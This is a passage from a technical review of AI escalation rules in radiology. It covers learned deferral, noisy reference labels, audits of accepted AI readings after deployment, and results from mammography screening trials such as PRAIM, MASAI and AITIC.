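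The study tested two ways to adjust for such changes. One version has a separate "escalate" output for each point in the working day. The other uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier cases and of whether the clinician got the last escalated one right. On chest radiographs from Stanford, ordinary learning to defer reached an average AUROC of 0.792 over 14 findings, while the two new versions reached 0.837 and 0.836. With a pattern of fatigue from an emergency department, ordinary learning to defer reached 0.774 and the new versions reached 0.807 and 0.806.

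These tests used a simulated radiologist. Mou and colleagues took the daily pattern from a study of tired residents and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so real gains would probably be smaller.

In a separate test on everyday photographs, Mou and colleagues found that removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points when the expert followed the usual pattern. Most of the benefit came from knowing the time. This is encouraging for radiology, where a biopsy result may arrive weeks after a shift ends. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the system receives it only for escalated cases. If the system stops escalating to a tired clinician, it gets no evidence that the clinician has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending that clinician an occasional case. They also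 warn that a hospital could use the accuracy records to monitor its staff.

### More clinicians, worse results

Adding clinicians can't make the best possible rule worse, because the rule need not use them, but it can damage training. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace the problem to the loss, which adds an "escalate" term for every clinician who was right. These terms take probability away from the labels.

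Suppose "present" is correct for 90% of similar images and each clinician is right on 80% of them. With one clinician, the network's best outputs are 0.50 for "present" and 0.06 for "absent". With eight, they fall to 0.12 and 0.01. The network therefore has a much smaller difference to learn from, and its own labels become less accurate.

The effect appeared with human annotators. On MiceBone, a collection of biological images, the error rate of the whole system rose from 15.2% with two annotators to 16.7% with eight, and coverage fell from 61% to 44%. On Chaoyang, a collection of tissue slides, the error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.4%. Liu, Cao and colleagues changed the loss so that each training case adds a term for only one clinician, the one the network rates highest among those who were right. With this loss and eight annotators, the error rates were 13.4% on MiceBone and 2.0% on Chaoyang.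 A department with many radiologists could also avoid the problem by treating them as a single group, as CoDoC does, but it could then no longer choose the best reader for a case.

### Learned rules against plain uncertainty

Learned rules should replace the simpler confidence scores only if they escalate the AI's errors at least as reliably. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned method used a loss function from Mao, Mohri and Zhong, and the other used the two-network design of Liu, Gallego and Barbieri.

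Both learned methods worked at low escalation rates, but balanced accuracy on the accepted images began to fall once one method escalated more than about 15% of cases and the other more than about 40%. The two-network design mostly escalated images with glaucoma, whether or not the AI had read them correctly. Small changes in the penalty for escalating caused large jumps in the number of escalated cases. Each new setting also required retraining, whereas a hospital using a plain uncertainty score only has to move the cut-off.

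The gap widened when Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images. The two-network design was then more likely to escalate correct readings than wrong ones. The best uncertainty score, which comes from sampling many slightly different versions of the network's weights, still worked. With Monte Carlo dropout, another uncertainty score, balanced accuracy fell as more cases were escalated, even on unaltered images. On real photographs from a different camera, every model classified glaucoma so poorly that the researchers did not compare escalation.

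The two-network design may have done well on chest radiographs and badly on glaucoma partly because the share of patients with disease differed. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri balanced their chest radiograph data so that about half of the patients had the finding, whereas glaucoma was rare. More importantly, both learned methods in the glaucoma comparison used a fixed penalty for escalating instead of clinicians' readings. The study is good evidence against training an extra "escalate" output when a hospital has no such readings, but it doesn't test whether real readings would have improved the learned rules.

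## Reference labels and audits after deployment

Building or checking an escalation rule requires comparing the AI output with a reference label, which is an answer treated as true. These labels come from people or software and can also be wrong. Wrong labels distort the threshold set before launch. Most cases in which the AI reading is accepted after launch have no label, because no clinician reads them.

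### Where the right answer comes from

| Reference label | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined from the radiology report | Almost nothing per image | None once the report exists | Software misreads the text, or the report leaves a finding out |
| One reader | One reading | Minutes to days | The reader overlooks a finding or has an unusual threshold for reporting it |
| Consensus panel | Three to five readings, plus time to settle disagreements | Days to weeks | The readers share a blind spot, or force an answer on an ambiguous image |
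| Biopsy | A procedure on the patient | Days to weeks | Only patients under suspicion have one, and the needle can miss the tumour |
| Follow-up | Matching of records | Months to years | Disease that began after the image looks like a miss, and some patients move away |

Most large public collections of chest radiographs use labels mined from radiologists' reports. Software searches each report for the names of findings and tries to determine whether the radiologist meant that each one was present. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show an image that the software labelled as pneumonia even though the report ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* describes the opposite mistake, in which an abnormal image can be labelled "no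 findings" because the radiologist wrote "no interval change".

Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 120 images from each of two US collections, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels in the Boston collection, and with 49% and 50% in the Stanford collection. The sample contained as many images labelled "lung cancer" as images labelled "no finding", so these percentages don't give error rates for the whole collections. The radiologists agreed with 15% to 40% of the "lung cancer" labels and 75% to 85% of the "no finding" labels.

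At least one radiologist rejected the Stanford label on 70 images. The original report matched the radiologist's reading for 64 of them, so most of the errors came from the text extraction. A department can avoid text extraction if its radiologists fill in a structured form with a grade for each finding, as in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*.

A single reader is also a weak reference. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists gave opposite verdicts on about a fifth of the images. According to *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, possible reasons for such differences include the reader's experience, choice of terms and familiarity with locally common diseases.

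Biopsy is the strongest evidence about a particular lump, but it can't show how often a rule accepts a missed cancer, because nobody orders a biopsy when the AI and the clinicians all read a mammogram as normal.

### Correct outputs that count as failures

Labels taken from a report can differ from labels taken from the image, even when a person reads the report. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists labelled the images by majority vote, and another radiologist labelled the summary section of each report.

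For an enlarged heart, 101 studies were labeled positive from the image but negative from the report. For pleural effusion, 65 were labeled negative from the image but positive from the report. If an AI gave exactly the same labels as the five radiologists, a test against the reports would therefore count 101 false alarms for enlarged hearts and 65 missed effusions.

Jain and colleagues found several reasons for the mismatch. Patients in intensive care have many radiographs, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart again unless it has changed. Some findings appear in the body of the report but not in its summary. The radiologists who wrote the reports could also see earlier images, so they described effusions as "decreased" when the panel of five radiologists saw too little fluid to label. In such cases the report may well be closer to the truth than the panel's label.

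A small amount of label noise can hide a good escalation rule. Suppose an AI misreads 30 of 1,000 images for one finding, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random:

- Of the 970 correct outputs, about 48.5 look wrong.
- Of the 30 wrong outputs, about 1.5 look correct.
- The test therefore counts 77 failures, an error rate of 7.7% instead of 3%.

Nearly two thirds of those apparent failures are actually correct outputs. They have the same confidence scores as other correct outputs, so a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 for detecting failures would appear to have an AUROC of 0.61. A team could therefore reject a useful signal.

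Having a panel re-read the 77 apparent failures would remove most of the noise with far less work than re-reading every case. It would also favour the AI, because cases in which the AI and the label made the same mistake would not be re-read. The panel should therefore also re-read a random sample of the apparent successes. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* studies how to choose which cases to relabel when resources are limited. It uses NIH radiographs from a set of 30,000 that a board of radiologists had reassessed.

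Label errors can also make a rule look too safe, as they did with Angelopoulos and colleagues' head CT thresholds.

### Labels made with an AI's help

Showing annotators a suggested label saves time, but several people who see the same suggestion can make the same mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier research in which errors in pre-filled labels were more systematic than errors by people working alone. It warns that agreement between annotators may then overstate label quality.

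*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a crossover experiment on this. In it, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training each judged 50 knee radiographs for osteoarthritis in two sessions 28 days apart, one with an AI and one without. In the AI session, students gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and a heatmap, and could change their answer.

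The researchers had chosen the 50 images from a public collection so that the AI's reading matched the collection's label on 35 of them. The AI had also been trained on those labels. Measured against the same labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it.

One radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the old labels or the AI's predictions. They placed 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade between normal and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's labels was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, and the difference was not significant in the main analysis.

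Most of the apparent benefit was on the doubtful images. After seeing the AI, the students changed 12% of their answers on those images, compared with 7% on the clear ones. Of the changes on doubtful images, 116 moved the answer to the collection's label and 26 moved it away. Scoring against the collection's labels counts this net shift towards the labels as an improvement, although the panel couldn't say which answer was right.

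The study doesn't show that the AI had copied errors in the collection. The AI matched the old label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, a lower rate than on the other images (18 of 22). The choice of images also mattered more than the relabelling, since the old labels gave a similar, non-significant gain on the 27 clear images.

The panel isn't a firm standard either, because its members agreed on the five grades only slightly more than they would by chance (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the measured benefit depends on the reference. Radiologists might also be harder to sway than students.

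### REVEAL-CXR

The Radiological Society of North America used suggested labels to save experts' time. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, describe the resulting collection, REVEAL-CXR:

1. A language model extracted the abnormal findings from 13,735 chest radiograph reports, and another model matched them to 12 standard labels.
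2. The team selected 1,000 studies, each with at least one suggested label.
3. Three of 17 chest radiologists checked each study. They saw the image and the suggested labels but not the report, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".
4. The team kept studies with at least two "agree all" votes, of which there were 381, and chose 200 of those, with a preference for rare or multiple findings.

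Choosing one of three options should be quicker than labelling an image from scratch, although the paper doesn't report how much time this saved. The radiologists clearly didn't approve everything, since a majority withheld full agreement on 619 of the 1,000 studies. This also limits the time saved, because the 3,000 readings produced only 200 finished studies, or 15 readings for each.

The radiologists saw the suggestions before they gave an opinion, so they may have repeated errors in them. If a report had missed a faint nodule, the suggestion would omit it too, and two readers in a hurry might click "agree all". No group labelled the same images without suggestions, so the study can't measure how often this happened. Wei and colleagues expect no loss of accuracy because three radiologists check every imaging study, but the three opinions are not fully independent if all three start from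 the same list.

Selecting only agreed studies also removes many of the ambiguous images that an escalation rule has to handle, and the collection has no normal radiographs. A team can use the collection to compare models, but not to estimate how many errors a rule will let through in ordinary work. A team that adopts the method could have radiologists label a random tenth of the images without suggestions and compare those labels with the ones made with suggestions.

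### One row of the dataset

A hospital needs its own records to set a threshold and to check it later. One row for a single finding on a chest radiograph could look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Coded patient number, frontal view, emergency department, 14 March | Links to later records and allows results by patient group |
| Scanner | Manufacturer, model, detector, software version | Shows whether errors began with new equipment |
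| AI | Product version, threshold, versions of supporting software | Separates results before and after an update |
| Signals | Pneumothorax score 0.12, distance from training images 4.1, five of five networks agree | Lets the team test a different rule on old cases |
| Route | Accepted, then drawn for audit with a probability of 2% | Supplies the weight for estimating errors |
| Reading before seeing the AI | Small pneumothorax, reader 7 | Gives an independent opinion |
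| Reading after seeing the AI | Unchanged | Shows whether the AI swayed the reader |
| Reference label | Present, panel of three, 22 March | Records the kind of label as well as the answer |
| Later outcome | Larger pneumothorax on a radiograph of 16 March | Can correct all the earlier answers |

Both reading fields stay empty for an accepted case outside the audit. The database should record the reason for every empty field, because a missing AI output could otherwise be mistaken for a negative one.

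In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe PACS-AI, open-source software that runs imaging models inside hospitals. Its developers report installations at six Canadian sites. The software logs each model's inputs, outputs, version and times, along with what the clinician did. Clinicians can agree or disagree with an output, enter a corrected label, and flag poor image quality.

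When a model doesn't run, PACS-AI stores the reason. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs failed over about six weeks in summer 2026, all because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. An escalation rule would have to send every such case to a clinician.

### Errors that nobody sees after launch

In the example at the start, the AI misread 60 of 1,000 cases and the rule escalated 36 of those 60. A clinician can find those 36 errors, but the other 24 are in accepted cases, and the hospital's records don't show that the AI misread them.

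The number of recorded AI errors can even fall while care gets worse. Suppose a new scanner makes the AI more confident in its wrong readings, so that the rule escalates only 20 of the 60. Clinicians will report fewer AI errors than before, although the other 40 now reach patients without a clinician checking them.

Feedback buttons don't give a reliable measure of accuracy. At the Montreal site, clinicians rated 638 outputs over 13 weeks, covering only 14.9% of the reports the software returned. Of those ratings, 78.1% were positive. Depending on the unrated reports, the true share of good outputs could in principle be anywhere from 12% to 97%. Kadoury and colleagues point out that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than others, so the agreement rate is a biased estimate of accuracy.

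Before launch, a hospital can avoid the problem with a silent trial, in which the software runs on every case but clinicians don't see its output. They read all the images as usual, so even cases the rule would have accepted get an independent reading. After launch, someone has to plan for those readings. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

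### A random audit

The remedy is an audit sample, a random set of accepted cases that the hospital gives to a clinician. Suppose a rule has accepted 10,000 AI readings. The hospital draws 200 of these cases, a clinician reads the images without seeing the AI output, and 3 of the AI readings turn out to be wrong.

- The estimated error rate is 3/200, or 1.5%.
- The estimated number of errors among all 10,000 is 150.
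- The exact 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, or roughly 30 to 430 errors.

If the hospital tolerates 2%, this audit can't settle whether the rule is safe. With 12 errors in 800 cases, the estimate would still be 1.5%, but the interval would narrow to about 0.8% to 2.6%. (Proving that a rate is below a strict limit takes even more cases, as the calculations for thresholds showed.)

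The interval accounts only for sampling error, but the clinician doing the audit can also be wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in screening mammography, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. If the clinician finds only three quarters of the AI's errors, 3 observed errors correspond to 4 real ones, and the estimate rises from 150 to 200.

Doctors may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) audited AI decisions about patients' care rather than images, and physicians' agreement on whether a decision contained an error had a kappa of only 0.28. Hospitals should therefore define what counts as an error before the audit starts and have a panel settle disputed cases.

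A simple random sample provides little information about rare diseases. With 6 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms, a sample of 200 would include only about one missed cancer even if the AI had missed them all.

### Auditing risky cases more often

A hospital can find more errors by sampling more of the cases that look risky, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* divides the cases into groups, draws *n* of the *N* cases in each group, and counts each sampled case *N*/*n* times.

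Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 accepted readings were close to the cut-off, and the hospital audits 100 of those and 100 of the other 9,000:

| Group | Accepted | Audited | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cut-off | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Far from it | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | | 6 | 140 |

The estimated error rate is 1.4%. Without the weights, 6 errors in 200 cases would suggest 3%, more than twice as much.

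The weighted audit gives the team more errors to study, but not necessarily a more precise total, because each error found in the larger group adds 90 to the estimate. If the true error rates are 5% in the smaller group and 1% in the larger, the standard error is about 90 errors, slightly worse than the 80 or so for a plain random sample of the same size. If the rates are 10% and 0.2%, it is about 50, compared with about 75. Oversampling therefore improves the total only when the confidence score concentrates the errors in the smaller group, which the audit should also check. The team will find confident mistakes only if it keeps a substantial share of the sample in the apparently safe group.

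Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the audit to adjust the threshold after each case. Their target, *α*, is the share of all AI errors that may escape review. (In the opening example that share is 24 of 60, or 40%.) In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. If the confidence score is below the threshold *τ*, a clinician reads the case.
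2. Otherwise, a clinician reads it with a small probability, for example 2%.
3. When a reading reveals an AI error, the threshold changes by *η*(1 − *π* − *α*)/*π*, where *π* is the probability that this case had of getting a reading and *η* sets the size of the steps.

With *α* at 10% and *η* at 0.001, an error below the threshold has *π* = 1 and lowers the threshold by 0.0001. An error in a spot check has *π* = 0.02 and raises the threshold by 0.044, 440 times as much. The larger step makes sense because each error in a 2% spot check represents about 50 errors among the cases above the threshold.

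The method does not assume that future patients resemble past ones. The difference between the expected share of escaped errors and the target is at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of AI errors, where *γ* is the spot-check probability. With the values above, guaranteeing a difference of no more than five percentage points requires 21,000 AI errors. An AI that misreads 6% of images would make that many errors over 350,000 images.

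Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. They also assume that the auditor is always right, and their experiments cover text and data labelling, not medical images. A hospital could still use the random spot checks and the weights without adjusting the threshold automatically.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Hospitals discover some errors without an audit. A patient with a missed pneumothorax may return the next day, and a missed breast cancer may cause a lump a year later. If the patient goes to another hospital, the first hospital may never learn of the error.

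A cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from a whole region, can fill this gap. The hospital matches its accepted mammograms against the registry to find women later diagnosed with cancer, and a panel re-reads their original images. If 20 women are diagnosed within two years and the panel can see the cancer on 5 of the old mammograms, those 5 are probably misses. The other 15 cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time. The panel should read these images mixed with normal ones, because radiologists will look harder for a cancer if they know one appeared later.

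Registry matching covers every accepted case, so it can find rare misses that a sample of 200 would not contain. But it is slow. By the time two years of diagnoses are available, the hospital may have changed the scanner, the AI version and the threshold, and staff can tell which combination accepted the image only from the stored row. A registry also can't reveal false alarms or diseases other than cancer.

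Registry data can also contain errors. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025) describes the use of language software at the BC Cancer Registry in Canada and recommends that experts review some of the software's output.

Even a short delay before the reference test can affect the reference label. One PACS-AI model estimates how well the heart pumps from X-ray video of its arteries, and researchers checked its estimates against a later ultrasound scan. Its measured performance was lower when the ultrasound came more than two days after the X-ray. The patient's heart may have changed between the two tests, so some estimates counted as errors may have been correct when the AI made them.

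### After a new scanner or a software update

Thresholds set on one set of images can miss disease or over-report it on another. The NIH thresholds missed nearly all the oedema at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan found the opposite problem when they trained seven networks on radiographs from a Spanish hospital and tested them on Stanford's. With thresholds set on the Spanish images, every network had an average sensitivity of at least 99% over six labels but a specificity below 5%, so it would report disease in almost everyone.

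A hospital can't tell in advance which way its own threshold will fail, so it needs new labels after a change:

1. The team runs the AI on a fixed set of old images and checks that the outputs are the same as before.
2. As with a new product, clinicians read every new image until there are enough labelled cases.
3. The team sets the threshold on some of these cases and tests it on the rest.
4. Once the rule starts accepting cases again, the audit count starts from zero.

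PACS-AI's developers supply ten benchmark examinations with each model, and a new site has to reproduce the expected predictions before deployment. They added this check after different versions of a standard programming library processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. The check can detect a change in the AI's software but not in the scanner, because the benchmark images stay the same. To detect a scanner change, the hospital has to look at new images. If PACS-AI's monitoring finds a widening performance gap between patient groups, the model goes back to a silent trial, and the site returns to an earlier version if the problem persists.

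*Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns that repeating an audit after every change will be hardest where vendors update their products often. A hospital that audits 200 accepted cases a month will have audited 2,400 after a year if the software version stays the same. If the vendor releases an update every month, the hospital can audit only 200 cases per version, and 3 errors among them would again give an interval of 0.3% to 4.3% for the error rate.

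## Results from mammography screening

Researchers have tested escalation more thoroughly in breast screening than anywhere else in radiology. The programmes are large, many already have two radiologists read each mammogram, and cancer registries later reveal some of the cancers that both readers missed. Some studies simulate an escalation rule on old mammograms, while others follow radiologists who use the software in ordinary work. A Swedish team randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In most of the studies that were not simulations, a radiologist still looked at the mammograms that the AI had classed as normal, so few of the results directly test accepting an AI reading without a radiologist's review.

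### A simulation on German mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a rule with two cut-offs on the AI's score. Like CoDoC, the rule accepts the AI's reading of "normal" below the lower cut-off and "suspicious" above the upper one, and a radiologist decides the cases in between.

In the main setting, 97% of the cancers in a separate validation set scored above the lower cut-off, and 98% of the healthy women scored below the upper one. The larger test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. For escalated examinations, the researchers reused the decisions that radiologists had recorded at the time. The table shows the effect of moving the lower cut-off while the upper one stays at 98%:

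| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly accepted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Rule, 95% of cancers above lower cut-off | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| Rule, 97% of cancers above lower cut-off | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Rule, 99% of cancers above lower cut-off | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologist, but the two together did better than either alone. In the main setting, false alarms fell from about 66 to 57 per 1,000 healthy women, and sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points.

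The lower cut-off reduces the number of readings but misses about 3% of the cancers, including some that the radiologist had found. The upper cut-off more than offsets this loss by catching cancers that one of the two radiologists had missed. When Leibig and colleagues kept the lower cut-off at 97% and moved the upper one from 99% to 95%, sensitivity rose from 88.4% to 92.1% and specificity fell from 95.0% to 92.1%.

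Two radiologists read each mammogram in German screening. The simulation replaces only one of them for the accepted cases, so the other would still read every mammogram. The data include only cancers that screening had found, so the sensitivity of 89.8% is a share of the cancers found by double reading. Cancers that both radiologists missed don't affect this figure. Vara, which develops the software, funded the study.

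### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, an observational study of a later version of Vara's software in everyday use. The study ran at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It involved 119 radiologists, and the analysis included 461,818 women.

The software has two features, both based on the AI's score. The first tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. The second, a safety net, activates only when the radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious that the AI scored among the most suspicious. It then shows an alert, marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

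Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software for each examination. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report in Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079.

The AI's output influenced which viewer radiologists chose, because the worklist showed the normal tags before they made the choice. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had better tools for suspicious images. As a result, 59.4% of the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group.

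To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given the AI's prediction and the radiologists involved. The correction made a large difference, especially to the recall rate, the share of women invited back for further tests:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
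|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and the recall rate was about the same. Before adjustment, recall was 16% higher with AI. The adjusted figures are better because the two groups clearly differed, but the finding on recall depends heavily on the statistical model. A placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, gave a 0.8% difference in detection, but its confidence interval (−9.9% to 11.6%) is too wide to rule out a moderate remaining bias.

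More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

Much of the gain probably came from the safety net. Radiologists saw its alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers in the AI group.

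Radiologists in PRAIM still read every examination that the AI tagged as normal, so the study does not test accepting those results unread. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these examinations, compared with 67 seconds on each of the others. Across both groups, the AI tagged 262,055 examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women and found 45 cancers. If nobody had read the tagged examinations, 3,022 women would have avoided an unnecessary recall and 45 would have left with an undetected cancer.

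Eisemann and colleagues calculated the AI group's results under such a policy, which is roughly what Vara's 2026 certification allows. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall would have been 15.0% lower. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Total reading time would have fallen less, by about 43% based on the reading times above, because the tagged examinations were already quicker to read.

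Observational data from Denmark show similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, with AI-assisted reading in the national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reader workload fell by a third.

### Routing by uncertainty

In a 2025 study described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used an AI that estimates both the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

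This retrospective simulation used 41,469 examinations from Utrecht. Unlike the German simulation, it included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative result. There were 34 interval cancers and 332 cancers found by screening. The team set the cut-offs on half of the women and tested the rule on the other half.

The researchers compared several measures of uncertainty and chose the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. The entropy of a yes-or-no output depends only on its probability, so the rule is close to a pair of cut-offs on the region's score. Its success therefore doesn't show that a separate kind of uncertainty signal is necessary.

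The AI read 38% of the examinations alone. With the rule, recall was 23.6 per 1,000 and cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 with double reading. Among the examinations the AI read alone, it found 85.4% of the cancers and double reading found 88.9%. At the reported cancer rate, that group contained about 77 cancers, so the AI missed about three more than double reading did.

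Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the rule would save fewer readings in a programme that screens many of them. The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom suggested that it might be more acceptable for radiologists to review those recalls, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

A related approach appeared at the society's conference in December 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes software that sorts its predictions into reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain zones. It advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement when a prediction is uncertain. Radiologists read every case, so the zones only guide how far they trust the AI.

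Mean sensitivity was 95% with the zones (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly. Negative predictive value rose from 66.4% without AI to 94.6% with the zones. In ordinary screening, well over 99% of negative readings are correct, so the test set must have contained an unusually high share of cancers, perhaps about half. Results from such a set are a poor guide to recall or workload in a real programme, and the presenters called for larger reader studies.

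### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI-supported screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, the software scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

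At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the rule decided whether a second one did too. Radiologists also saw the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious regions. When the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 306 women in the interim analysis, the examination went to standard double reading.

That analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both. The cancer detection rate in the full trial was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

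A higher detection rate doesn't show that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers, since some of the additional ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported it for nearly 106,000 women:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
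|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The confidence interval includes zero change, so the trial did not establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as established.

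The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but some of it could come from finding more harmless cancers, because sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. However, the expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

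The MASAI results support having one radiologist instead of two read about nine in ten mammograms, at least with this software and readers who were mostly experienced. They can't establish that it would be safe for no radiologist to read them.

### Low-score mammograms with no human reader

Retrospective studies have often simulated a rule under which no radiologist reads mammograms with low AI scores. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes one such study, in which the AI cleared normal mammograms, recalled suspicious ones and left the rest to radiologists. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with non-inferior sensitivity.

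The Spanish trial AITIC prospectively tested a similar policy in Córdoba, where researchers had already simulated it on older examinations (AuntMinnie, *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*). According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, radiologists in the AI strategy read only examinations with a score above 7. AITIC used software from the same company as MASAI.

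The trial put each of its 31,301 examinations through both strategies rather than randomising women between them, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. Radiologists did not read low-score mammograms in the AI strategy but still read them in the standard one, so no woman depended on the AI alone. This protected the participants and let researchers compare both strategies on the same images.

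Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancers detected rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more women per 1,000.

The increases in detection and recall came from ordinary digital mammograms. Both rates remained stable for tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. The workload fell by about the same amount for both types of imaging.

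In AITIC, mammograms with low AI scores went unread, and radiologists had AI support when they read the rest. AI support can raise detection, but leaving mammograms unread can only lower it. Detection rose overall, but radiologists may still have found more cancers if they had also read the low-scoring mammograms. A programme could have them do so and keep the AI support.

Other studies estimate more directly how many cancers could be missed, because they counted cancers among examinations that the AI rated low. The table gives these cancers as a share of all cancers found at screening. The Norwegian figures come from a retrospective tomosynthesis study that Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

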